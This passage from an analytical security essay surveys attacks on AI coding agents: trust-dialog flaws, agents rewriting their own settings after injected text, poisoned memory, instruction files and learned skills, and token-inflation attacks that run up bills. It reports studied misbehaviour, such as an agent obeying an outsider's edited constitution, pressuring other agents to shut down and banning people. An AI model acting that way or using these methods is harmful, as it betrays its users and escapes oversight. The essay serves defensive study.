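The first flaw involved hooks, which are commands that the runtime executes automatically at fixed points, for example to tidy up a file after each edit. Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder and implied that it would seek permission before executing anything. Once the user agreed, however, a hook from the repository ran without asking for permission. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

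The researchers then looked for a way to run a program without any consent. They found that a repository could define MCP servers and approve them in advance on the user's behalf. Their program started while the trust question was still on the screen. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the official record of this flaw (CVE-2025-59536), lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version. Anthropic's fix prevents MCP servers from starting before the user approves them, whatever the repository's settings contain.

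The last flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret code Anthropic uses to identify an account and bill it. A repository could change the address where Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code sent some of these requests, which included the key, before the user had answered the trust question, so the attacker received the key. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-21852, fixed in version 2.0.65. Claude Code now makes no requests until the user has confirmed trust.

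This kind of attack can also lead to resource exhaustion if the attacker steals a key. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that the attacker could then run queries at the victim's expense, use up the account's credit or fill the team's shared storage. The attacker wouldn't need the victim's agent to do any of this.

The effects resemble those of the Copilot, Amp and Kiro flaws, but the two kinds of attack need different fixes. Write protection doesn't stop a file that arrived with the download, because the agent never writes it, so the vendor has to control what the runtime loads. The stranger's note works even if the developer is asked at startup whether to trust the invoicing project, because the developer does trust it and has said so. To stop that attack, the vendor has to control what the agent writes.

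AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious project run code when a user opened its folder. AWS fixed the flaw in Kiro 0.8.0, but the attack by Fishbein and Segal, in which the agent wrote the settings itself, worked in versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16.

Runtimes have also repeatedly had flaws in what they load. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) reported in November that Claude Code could trigger code from a project before asking whether the user trusted the project. This happened when Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a package manager. The settings involved belonged to Yarn, so checking Claude Code's own settings file would not have revealed them. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reported that Amazon Q, another coding assistant from AWS, automatically loaded MCP servers from project files, so the developer only had to open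 a malicious repository for the attack to work.

Developers have to answer a trust question before they have seen much of the project, and their answer covers everything in it. In their analysis of agent skills, Li and colleagues criticize a similar arrangement, in which one approval grants lasting permissions. The answer can also go out of date, because a later contribution may add a malicious settings file to a repository that was harmless when the developer accepted it. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that reviewers tend to examine settings files less carefully than code, and they recommend reviewing both with the same rigour.

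### Is this ordinary privilege escalation?

A security engineer might object that none of this is specific to AI. An account that can edit the list of administrators is effectively an administrator, and engineers have long known not to let a program write the policy that restricts it. On this view, Copilot, Amp and Kiro had a familiar design error.

The official records largely agree, since they file these flaws under weaknesses that existed before AI agents did:

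| Flaw | Who supplies the configuration | Weakness on record | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773, Copilot | The agent, following injected text | Command injection | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-10591, Kiro | The agent, following injected text | Incorrect permission assignment | 8.6 |
| CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | Whoever edits the repository | Code injection | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code | Whoever edits the repository | Poorly protected credentials | 5.3 |

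(Copilot's score uses an older version of the severity scale, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.)

*Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (OpenCVE, 2026) classifies the Kiro weakness as "incorrect permission assignment", which fits better than command injection, the class Microsoft chose for Copilot. Engineers usually fix command injection by neutralizing the characters that a program would interpret as a command, but this doesn't work for a language model. Classifying the weakness as a permission error makes the file the thing to fix, and a vendor can protect a file.

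The objection is right about the flaws that are exploited through a hostile file already in the repository. The runtime loads the file too early, a mistake that any program that reads project settings could make. The objection is also right about the remedy for the other flaws, since developers don't have to solve prompt injection to make Kiro ask before it changes its list of servers.

To change a conventional program's policy file, an attacker generally needs a bug in the program, stolen credentials or code already running on the machine. Copilot's file editor had no such bug. A comment in plain English led the model to call the editor, which wrote the change as it was designed to do. The attacker doesn't have to write the settings either. In Fishbein's demonstration, Kiro worked out the configuration from a web page's description of the server.

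Anyone who can publish a web page or submit a note to a repository can therefore try this attack. It is less reliable, because the model may summarize the page and ignore the instruction, but trying again takes almost no effort.

At least one newer weakness class reflects the difference. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists a November 2025 flaw that Microsoft attributed to improper validation of a generative model's output. It is unclear from the entry whether the agent changed its own settings. Still, under this class, the fault lies in software that acts on a model's output without checking it, which describes the Copilot and Kiro cases well.

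Embrace The Red predicts that even without an attacker, agents will read their own documentation, discover the relevant settings and loosen them to finish a task. If this happens, requiring the developer's approval before the agent writes the change would still work, but training a model to recognize hostile text would not, because there would be no hostile text.

Even if the settings are fully protected, an agent may still be able to run code it has written. The invoicing agent has to edit the program and run its tests, and the tests are code too. If neither step needs approval, the agent can write new code and run it through the tests. Limiting the damage from that code requires restricting what the tests can access when they run.

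## Changing the agent's memory, standing instructions and skills

Kiro now asks the developer before its agent changes the list of tool servers, which developers can accept because such changes are rare. Writing to memory, however, is a routine part of the agent's job. If the invoicing developer mentions that the company's clients expect dates with the day first, the developer wants the agent to note this without asking and still follow it next month. An operator could make the memory files read-only, but then the agent couldn't save what it learns, and the developer would have to explain the project again in every session.

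A hostile memory is also harder to recognize than a setting that turns off every confirmation, which looks dangerous to anyone who knows what it does. Memories are written in ordinary English, and the stranger's note could add one that the developer might well have written, saying, for example, that the project's tests need a certain old version of a library. Whether that entry is legitimate depends on who wanted it there, and the text file doesn't record that.

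### How text from one session reaches the next

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, describe the process with an update rule:

M(j+1) = F(M(j), C(j))

M(j) is the agent's memory at the start of session j. C(j) is the transcript of that session, including the web pages and tool results the agent read. F is the procedure that turns M(j) and C(j) into M(j+1), the memory for the next session. The model doesn't change. In the invoicing example, the stranger's paragraph enters C(j) when the agent opens the note, and it remains after the session only if F carries some of it into M(j+1). The stranger doesn't need access to the memory store, because the victim's own system runs F.

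One common version of F is a sliding window. It joins the new transcript to the old memory and cuts off the oldest text once the total exceeds a fixed length L:

M(j+1) = Truncate(M(j) ⊕ C(j), L)

Another design is a retrieval memory, which stores separate entries in a database and later fetches the ones closest in meaning to the user's new request. With either design, the agent can lose access to earlier information, because the window drops old text and the database doesn't return entries unrelated to the request.

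The attack has a storage phase and a trigger phase. In the storage phase, the user gives the agent a harmless task, the agent reads a page that the attacker controls, and it saves the hidden instruction to memory along with the useful content. In the trigger phase, which happens in a later session, the user asks for something unrelated, the runtime puts the saved instruction back into the context, and the agent acts on it. Yang and colleagues wrote their instruction to persist whether the memory is a window or a database. In a window, the instruction gets the agent to renew the text before it drops out. In a database, it resembles many different requests, so searches keep returning it.

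They tested a simple web agent with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. They exposed the agent to the hostile page, then gave it 20 unrelated tasks, and averaged the results of three such runs. The baselines were four ordinary prompt injections that made no attempt to persist. In the sliding window, the baselines' text disappeared once the window filled, but the persistent instruction was still present after every task. In the database, the attack left about 240 copies of itself, compared with about 100 for the baselines, and a search for the 50 closest entries returned about 23 malicious ones. When the agent's memory was the unedited history, it carried out the malicious command in about 77% of tasks.

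The database agent completed 300 baited tasks before the measurement began, and the window agent completed three, although the paper describes the attack as one exposure turning into lasting control. Few agents would visit an attacker's page 300 times. The success rate also fell sharply when F rewrote the history before saving it, to about 12% when the agent stored a reflection on each session and to between 3% and 15% when it stored distilled lessons. Yang and colleagues argue that rewriting the history isn't a valid defence because an instruction that gets through can become a permanent rule. That risk remains, but no other change they tested reduced the success rate nearly as much.

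### Instruction and knowledge files

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested how Claude Code and Codex respond to hostile rules planted in the text files that guide them. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and put each of three rules in the file where it would look most natural. The rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md was to write code that prints the user's private login key. The rule in a file of technical preferences was to use an old version of a library with known security holes. The rule in a file on general behaviour was to recommend a particular credit card.

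The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary task, ten times for each combination of model and rule. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of runs in which it obeyed the rule. For the last column, they ran a separate sequence of three sessions, also ten times per combination, and checked whether the rule was still in the files at the end.

| Model and agent | Prints the key | Installs the old library | Recommends the card | Rule survives, average |
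|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 80 | 100 | 10 | 86.7 |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 0 | 90 | 0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 30 | 0 | 40 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0 | 80 | 100 | 73.3 |

The results tables include no baseline from a clean workspace. This hardly matters for the login key, which no agent would print by chance, but GPT-5.5 might sometimes have recommended that card without the rule. Each rule was also in a different file, so the figures can't show whether differences in the results came from the file or the rule.

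GPT-5.2 scored zero for the old library because it didn't run the installation. It still accepted the rule as legitimate, so the score doesn't show that it resisted the attack. In one case it copied the rule into AGENTS.md, where the runtime would load it in every session, and left the installation to the user.

Opus 4.7 obeyed the planted rules less often than Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, yet it left them in place more often than any other model. When it found the credit card rule, it typically told the user that the rule looked like an injection, ignored it, and offered to delete it. Such caution is sensible in an agent that may be wrong about what its user wants. But if the user misses the warning, the rule is still there for the next session, and the user may by then have switched to a cheaper model that obeys it. The Codex models more often deleted the login key rule and wrote a security rule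 of their own in its place. (The paper's text says that rules survived more often with Codex, but its table shows the opposite.)

Gadgil and colleagues also tried to get the agents to write hostile rules into their own files after reading outside content. They had little success, even though the workspace's guidance told the agents to save anything that might be useful later. This is only rough evidence, because they don't give the number of attempts. Still, the invoicing developer seems to be at less risk than Yang and colleagues' results would suggest. Yang and colleagues' sliding window saved the session's text automatically, whereas a model in Claude Code or Codex has to choose to edit the file and may decline.

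An attacker can also plant instructions in the CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files that developers copy from public repositories, because anyone who copies a file adopts every rule in it. Gadgil and colleagues also describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory, and a campaign, documented by the security company Snyk, in which malicious skills altered the files that guide OpenClaw. Anthropic has since closed the route Cisco used.

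*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes OpenClaw's files. Five hold the agent's persona, its operating instructions, its conventions for using tools and a profile of the user, and the runtime adds these five to the context on every turn. MEMORY.md holds long-term memory, and dated files hold daily logs. HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist the agent consults every 30 minutes by default. Before the runtime condenses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit all of these files, including its operating instructions.

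In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, proposed that the two of them write a constitution for a chat server. Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents were to behave in particular ways.

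When the researcher asked Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the entry, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server because a table in the constitution listed them as banned. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

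Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so "half the time" isn't a rate that applies elsewhere. They also gave the agents unrestricted shell access and let outsiders message them directly, against OpenClaw's security recommendations. The saved link would be a problem under stricter settings too. Once Ash had stored it, the attacker could change the agent's instructions on another website without touching the memory file, so an owner who compared today's file with last week's would see no difference.

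### Skills that the agent writes from experience

Some agents turn records of past tasks into skills. If an agent has worked out how to send a monthly batch of invoices, it can save the procedure and skip the trial and error next time. An attacker who gets a poisoned record into that history can cause the agent to write a harmful skill itself. The skill might leak data or, less seriously, waste tokens every time the agent uses it.

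In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, with one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. Of the 150 task records they prepared, 65 presented a harmful action as routine work, such as a backup, 65 described the same kinds of action in openly malicious terms, and 20 were clean.

Turning a record into a skill made the attack much harder to spot. A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX extracted from them. For Anything2Skill, which the researchers fed the records as documents, the figures were 100% and 44.4%. The drop for SkillX may overstate the effect. SkillX extracted 264 skills from the 65 records, about four from each, and the judge may have been right not to flag some of them because they contained only the harmless parts of the task.

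The researchers then tested whether deleting the poisoned records would remove the danger. They ran the same 25 tasks three times. When a poisoned record was directly in the context, 17 tasks (68.0%) triggered a policy violation. When the agent instead had skills derived from the record, 10 did (40.0%). After the researchers deleted the records, 8 still did (32.0%). The paper's 80.0% persistence figure is 8 divided by 10, so it is a share of the attacks that worked through skills, not of all attacks attempted.

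A violation here means the agent selected a skill that a pattern matcher or the judge flagged as harmful. Nobody ran the skills against a live service. Deleting the records didn't change the skill library, so the two missing cases may be due only to chance in which skills the model picked.

In a larger test, the agent selected a harmful skill for 56.2% of 32 tasks related to the attacks and for 20.0% of 15 unrelated tasks. But 305 of the 356 skills in the agent's library came from poisoned records. If an attacker added only a few such records to a normal history, the agent would have far more legitimate skills to choose from.

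### Learning pipelines that run on their own

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call an agent self-evolving if it changes itself to improve on some measure, keeps the changes across sessions, and decides when to make them. They compared two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-5.

Hermes can acquire a skill in two ways. On Path A, someone installs the skill from a shared hub, and a security scanner checks it first. On Path B, a background process reviews recent conversations and writes new skills from them without any scan. The researchers tested 40 attack scenarios on each path, ten each against integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy, and ran each scenario three times.

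An attack "persisted" if the malicious skill reached the disk, whether or not it later did any harm. All 40 attacks persisted on Path B, which has no check. On Path A, the scanner blocked one of the 40 and flagged three others in some runs without stopping them. The paper's abstract reports that the scanner blocks 2.5% of attacks "on the evolution pathway", but that figure is for Path A.

OpenClaw, used for comparison, queued all 40 proposed changes for the user's approval. Lin and colleagues count this as a 100% block rate, which is too generous because the user can still approve a queued change. A busy user might well approve a skill like one of their Hermes examples, which looks like an ordinary utility but sends a login token to an outside address.

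Hermes skips the scan on Path B because it treats skills it wrote itself as safe. But the background process learns from conversations, which can include a stranger's document. If the invoicing agent worked this way, it could read the note on date formats, write a skill based on it, and then trust the skill as its own work.

### When ordinary praise teaches the wrong lesson

An agent can also become easier to attack even when nobody has tampered with what it learns from. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked an OpenClaw agent to read a document and complete the task described in it, then thanked the agent when it did so. The agent learned from this feedback, either by writing skills or through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In the test, the user asked only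 for a report on a new document, into which a third party had inserted a similar task.

The baseline was the same agent before it had learned anything. After twelve conversations, skill learning raised the average attack success rate for the model GPT-OSS-120B from 4.7% to 53.5%. Averaged over five tasks with 40 test documents each, the rate rose for every model tested. The increase ranged from 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points across four models with skills and from 3.0 to 39.3 points across three models with reinforcement learning. But under reinforcement learning, the rate rose in only 8 of 15 combinations of model and task.

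Wang and colleagues explain that praise rewards the action without showing the agent that the action was right only because the user had asked for it. Their control experiments, with Qwen3.8-27B on a single task, support this explanation. Attacks never succeeded before learning but succeeded 35.8% of the time after twelve praised conversations. When the user criticized the agent for carrying out the task, the success rate stayed at zero.

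The outcome also depends heavily on what the agent happens to write down. With the same model and the same task, one set of learned skills led to an attack success rate of 0% and another to 97.5%. The set with the 0% rate told the agent to check where an instruction came from and ask the user. A company that tests its agent only at installation therefore can't be sure how it will behave after a month of polite feedback.

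### Keeping hostile text out of memory

The simplest defence is to restrict what the agent may learn from. Anything2Skill has a mode that learns only from the user's own messages. In this mode it extracted skills from 10.8% of the disguised records in Ying and colleagues' test, compared with 41.5% when it read whole documents. This severely limits the agent, which can no longer save a procedure it worked out for itself, and the mode also ignores one-off tasks. Saving summaries is less restrictive and gave the large reduction in Yang and colleagues' experiment, though a summary may drop the exact command or file name that a later session needs. In either case, an agent like Ash should save a copy of an outside document, not a link that someone else can redirect.

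Developers can also mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts of this general kind, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. One prompt put markers around the current web page but not around the retrieved memory. Its failure shows that marking the web page does little once the attacker's instruction is in memory. Marking the memory itself remains untested.

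Marking worked better against the habits that agents learn from praise. Wang and colleagues marked tool results and required the user's authorization for any task inside them. The attack's success rate fell from 97.5% to 47.5% for an agent with learned skills and from 95.0% to 37.5% for one trained by reinforcement learning, but neither rate returned to its original 0%. Both agents still completed every task that the user had authorized.

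Better feedback had a larger effect. The attack's success rate was 5.8% after adding twelve conversations in which a document contained a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone. Adding twelve conversations about documents with no task left the rate almost unchanged, at 35.0%. Few users would think to praise an agent for something it didn't do, so a vendor would probably have to supply such examples.

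### Reviewing what the agent writes

Automated review has missed most poisoned skills so far. A language model that checked new skills before they entered the library blocked 9.2% of the poisoned ones in SkillX and 26.7% in Anything2Skill. Reviewers could catch more by reading a skill's contents before its description. In Ying and colleagues' test, the judge caught 36.7% of disguised SkillX skills when it saw only the contents, but 10.0% when it also saw the reassuring name and documentation.

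Watching what the agent does with a skill looks more promising. A monitor that blocked risky actions stopped every violation in 15 SkillX tasks, but two violations came back when the researchers combined it with the review. They suggest that the review removed some skills, so the agent chose others whose actions the monitor had no pattern for. With 15 tasks, this could also be chance. The same monitor barely helped with Anything2Skill, where 85.0% of tasks still triggered a violation. The rate fell to 20.0% after the researchers added patterns based on the attacks it had missed, though an attacker could respond by rewording again.

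Human approval is stricter, but it takes up the user's attention, and a user who is asked about every note will soon approve them without checking. Gadgil and colleagues propose dividing the files by importance. Changes to files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md would need explicit review, while ordinary knowledge files could supply facts but could not override safety rules. The invoicing agent could then record that the tests are slow without asking, but the developer would have to approve a new standing instruction. This seems a sensible compromise, although the researchers haven't tested it, and their own results show a weakness. The rule about the old library was in an ordinary knowledge file and looked like a plain fact about the project.

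### Tracing and undoing a compromise

If each memory and skill carried a record of its sources, the developer who discovered the stranger's note could find everything the agent had derived from it. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping such records, as do Ying and colleagues, who would also use them to review or remove derived skills whenever someone deletes a source. Neither group measured how well this works. Using the records to decide which memories to trust is difficult, because a coding agent learns mostly from files, error messages and documentation that other people wrote. If it distrusted every memory with an outside source, it would have little left to use.

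The other repair is to restore an earlier version. This is easy for text files under version control, such as CLAUDE.md, but impossible in Hermes, which according to Lin and colleagues keeps neither earlier versions of its skills nor a record of their origins. None of these experiments measured how well restoring a memory works, but they show what it can miss. In one case, deleting the poisoned records left the skills derived from them in place. In another, GPT-5.2 had moved a hostile rule into a different file.

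Ordinary project files can also carry the attack. In the three-session test, Haiku 4.5 obeyed the login key rule in 60% of first attempts and in all later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the program file from the first session, which already contained the hostile code and made the request look normal. Restoring only the memory files would have left that code in place.

Restoring an old version also discards whatever the agent has learned since, good and bad. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked the agent to read an email and send a colleague a summary. Learned skills raised the share of summaries that GPT-OSS-20B delivered from 44.2% to 97.5%. But with the same skills, the agent obeyed an injected instruction and added someone to a channel without authorization in 62.5% of conversations. It had never done this before learning the skills. Deleting them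 would stop this, but more than half of the summaries would again go unsent.

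## Driving up the number of tokens the agent is billed for

An attacker can run up the developer's bill without changing any file. Suppose the invoicing agent looks up library documentation through another company's MCP server, and an intruder takes over that server. Each lookup can then return a correct answer along with pages of padding and a suggestion to look up something else. The agent still corrects the date function, but the runtime keeps everything the server returned, and the model provider charges for it again on every later call.

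### What kept history costs

Let P be the number of tokens in the context at the first call, and T the number that each tool result adds. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last of N calls P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives the input for the whole session:

total input tokens = N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

With a starting context of 2,000 tokens, results of 1,000 tokens each and 20 calls, the agent is billed for 40,000 tokens of starting context and 190,000 tokens of kept results. The total is 230,000 tokens, or $0.69 at an assumed price of $3 per million. Only 21,000 of those tokens are new text, and the rest are repeats. Doubling the number of calls to 40 raises the total to 860,000 tokens, or $2.58, which is almost four times as much. Doubling the length of each result instead raises the total to 420,000 tokens.

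A single long document can be expensive if the agent reads it early. If a 10,000-token result arrives after the first of 20 calls, the model processes it in each of the remaining 19, which adds 190,000 tokens. The stranger's note could do this just by being long, without any instruction that the model could refuse. Text in the starting context costs even more over time. If an attacker gets 5,000 tokens added to AGENTS.md, every 20-call session from then on processes another 100,000 tokens.

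The formula leaves out the model's output, which also stays in the context, and it applies only if the runtime never condenses the history. Once a session is long enough to be condensed, the context window limits the size of each call, and the total grows in proportion to the number of calls, though each call is still expensive.

Providers often charge less for input that repeats the beginning of a recent call, because they can reuse the earlier computation. Suppose everything except the newest result is reused, at a tenth of the full price. The 20-call session then costs about $0.13 and the 40-call session about $0.37. The discount makes both much cheaper, but doubling the number of calls still nearly triples the cost, because the total amount of reused text grows with the square of the number of calls.

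How much caching saves a victim depends on the provider. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 20 short sessions on each of two services. Caching cut the cost by 50.2% on Mistral, where 57.9% of the input qualified for the lower price, but by only 0.9% on Groq, where 2.0% qualified.

### Denial of wallet and its three levers

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker cheaply triggers work that the victim pays for. Zhang and colleagues trace the formal definition to a 2021 paper by Kelly, Glavin and Barrett on serverless computing, in which customers pay for computing power as they use it. Unlike a conventional denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable, denial of wallet can leave the service working normally while the charges grow. A spending limit caps the developer's financial loss, but the attack may use up the money before the agent finishes,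 in which case the developer loses the agent's work.

Output usually has its own price, so the full bill is:

session cost = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

An attacker can raise the number of billed tokens by enlarging the input that the runtime keeps, getting the model to write more, or causing more model calls. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by these three methods. Most attacks combine them, because the model's output becomes input to later calls, and every extra call processes the whole history again.

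### Padding the kept input

Zhang and colleagues assume that the victim has already connected a remote tool and that the attacker controls only what the tool returns. The attacker has no password and no access to the victim's computer. The tool's results are in the correct format and look relevant, but they contain padding and a reason for the agent to make another call. Four of the six attacks use this method to enlarge the input that the agent keeps. Another makes the model write more, and the last spreads the extra calls over several tools.

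The experiments covered six model families in 243 runs, including ordinary sessions for comparison. The amplification factor was defined as a session's total input tokens divided by the input tokens of its first call. It was highest for Mistral Large, at 14,293. Yet the most expensive attack session cost only $3.40 at listed prices.

The ratio is large because the first input was small. The sessions began with a message of 2 to 10 tokens, to which the runtime added its own text. In the 20-call example above, the total of 230,000 tokens is 115 times the first input. The ratio would be 970 if the starting context were 200 tokens instead of 2,000, and 29.5 if it were 20,000. The kept tool results cost the same in all three cases. A session that began with 80 tokens and reached 14,293 times that amount would cost about $3.43 at $3 per million tokens.

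Ordinary sessions also have ratios well above 1, because their history grows too. In five of the six families, the median ratio for ordinary sessions was between 23.7 and 55.1. For Llama 3.3, the most direct attack had a median ratio of 39.8, slightly below the ordinary median of 42.3, because all nine attack runs ended within two turns.

Zhang and colleagues could assign a listed price to 69 attack sessions, with a median cost of $0.72. Of these, 51 cost more than $0.10, while none of the nine ordinary sessions with a price cost more than $0.025. The researchers capped the length and cost of their live experiments, so an attack could cost more than the $3.40 maximum they report. The loss would also multiply for a company that runs thousands of sessions a day.

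Padding alone is a modest problem in a short session but becomes serious when the agent keeps going. When the researchers cut off 44 recorded attacks after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less affected model families shrank from about 4-fold to 1.5-fold. In another test, where every session made exactly four tool calls, the direct attack cost 25% more than an ordinary session on Groq and 31% more on Mistral.

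Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3) date from 2024, and a current model may be quicker to notice that a tool's results are useless. But any agent that keeps its history and continues to call the tool will face the same growth in billed tokens, whichever model it uses.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

The obvious remedy is to stop sending old tool results back to the model. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies in 144 sessions, half on Groq and half on Mistral. The first kept every result in full. The second kept the newest result but replaced earlier ones with a short marker of their source. The third replaced earlier results with a summary of their facts, which the runtime generated by fixed rules, without another model call.

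In half the sessions, each new result repeated the facts the agent had gathered so far, so the agent no longer needed the old ones. On Groq, keeping the old results in full cost 22.3% more than deleting them and 21.2% more than compressing them. On Mistral, it cost 35.9% and 30.0% more, respectively.

In the other sessions, each result contained a different record that the agent needed at the end. With deletion, the agent solved only 2 of 12 tasks on each service. With compression, it solved 10 of 12 on one and 11 of 12 on the other, about as many as with the full history. A runtime that uses compression can therefore save most of the money without losing the information the agent needs.

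The savings were only around a hundredth of a cent per session because the sessions were short, although the formula suggests that they would grow quickly in longer ones. The tasks also delivered one clear record at a time, and a fixed rule would have more trouble with the output of a failed test, where the important line could be anywhere. If the invoicing agent's runtime summarized that output badly, the agent might have to run the tests again, which would add a call.

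Compression also doesn't stop the agent from making more calls, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with limits on input size, input growth, repeated calls and spending.

### Making the model write more

Providers limit how many tokens a model can write in one response, so an attacker can waste more tokens by inflating several responses. If the limit is M tokens, inflating n responses can waste up to n times M. A hostile tool server can do this by asking for long text in the arguments of each tool call, where the user is less likely to notice it than in the final answer.

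In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified benign MCP servers to request further calls with long arguments before returning the correct result. They left the tools' names and functions unchanged and used an automated search to improve the wording of the server's text.

The researchers tested six open models on two sets of simple tasks that each needed only one tool. Mistral Large generated an average of 87 tokens per query with the honest servers and 57,255 with the hostile ones, or 658 times as many. The abstract calls this an increase in "per-query cost", but the figure counts only output tokens, and bills also include input tokens. At an assumed $15 per million output tokens, the output for each query would cost $0.86 instead of about a tenth of a cent.

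Here too, a small baseline produces a large ratio. Seed-32B, a model from ByteDance, wrote 85,037 tokens per query under attack on the other set of tasks, far more than Mistral Large. But it wrote 1,298 with the honest servers, so its ratio was only 65.5, the lowest in the study.

Zhou and colleagues also tried an earlier attack that inflates a single response by planting a distracting puzzle for the model to think about. On Qwen-3-32B, it produced 8,743 tokens per query, while the hostile tool servers produced 65,273, which supports the argument about the limit.

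If the victim runs the model on their own machines, the attack increases electricity use and leaves less capacity for other work. For Llama 3.3, the energy used for one set of tasks rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. The attack also filled between 35% and 74% of the GPU memory available for stored context, up from less than 1% normally. Other users' unrelated work on the same machines ran at roughly half its usual speed.

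These results come from a simulator with fixed tool outputs. Its agent had no shell or other tool to produce the long text more cheaply, and no reason to look for another source when the server kept requesting more.

### Sending the agent round in circles

The third way to raise the bill is to make the agent place more calls, which works even when results and answers are short. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, built tools whose results recommend other tools. One result recommends an analysis, the next validation and another refinement, and the last sends the agent back to the beginning. Each recommendation sounds like good practice, just as a careful programmer checks a date function more than once, so the model has no obvious point at which to refuse.

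The researchers added 14 such tools to the 44 that a coding agent, Qwen-Code, already had. They used seven programming problems that every tested model could solve without the extra tools, and counted input and output together. The baseline was the same agent without the 14 tools:

| Model | Tokens without attack tools | Tokens with them | Ratio | Ratio of running times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
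| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 10.4 |

MiniMax-M2 has the highest ratio, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens. At $3 per million tokens, an average problem would cost about $101 with GLM-4.6 and about $20 with MiniMax-M2. Token use also varied widely between problems. GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on a single problem, more than half its total for all seven. The researchers had to force-stop several such runs, which produced no answer.

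The conditions favoured the attack. Sessions could run for up to 1,000 turns, and people hardly intervened. The hostile tools made up almost a quarter of the agent's tools, although the paper describes them as a small addition to a normal collection. The effect might be much smaller for a developer who connects one bad server among many, but it might not be, because a single tool whose output recommends calling it again is enough to cause a loop.

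In a second experiment, a general-purpose agent had 100 ordinary tools and the same 14 hostile ones, and token use rose by at most 14.6 times. For most combinations of model and task set, the agent wasted at least as much with the ordinary tools present as with the hostile tools alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that calls to ordinary tools break up the repetition and make it less conspicuous, but they didn't test this explanation.

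Another test used a method that shortens a model's reasoning by blocking words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Hostile tools still raised token use by up to 15.4 times, compared with using the same method without them. Shorter reasoning reduces the tokens used in each step, but not the number of steps.

An attacker who can only send questions, like a visitor to a company's website, can also cause extra calls. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) had a language model reword questions so that they kept their meaning but led the agent to use more tools. They tested six small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 1,775 questions.

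Rewording the questions added 0.9 to 3.6 tool calls on average, depending on the model and on whether the agent was limited to 15 or 40 calls. Li and Wang count calls rather than tokens, and the cost of a call depends on when it happens. With the values from the earlier example, one more call increases the input by about 56% in a three-call session but by under 10% in a 20-call session.

A hostile visitor could waste the company's money more simply by asking more questions. Rewording questions so that each one costs more matters mainly where the company limits how many a visitor can ask. The attack is a minor concern for a developer whose agent takes questions only from colleagues.

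### A malicious skill in a working agent

Most of these experiments used simplified agents, but in *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) installed a malicious skill in a complete copy of OpenClaw with its usual tools and files. The skill makes the agent complete several rounds of pointless verification before releasing the data the user asked for. These rounds add calls, require long text and leave their results in the history, so the skill increases token use in all three ways.

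The baseline is the median for normal requests to the same model without the skill. These are the figures at the most demanding of three settings:

| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, with the skill | Ratio | Cost, normal | Cost, with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.40 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.87 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
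| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.12 | $0.187 | $1.011 |

The ratio for input ranged from 2.74 to 16.40 across all three settings. Zhang and colleagues cite a 6- to 7-fold increase for Clawdrain, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the paper.

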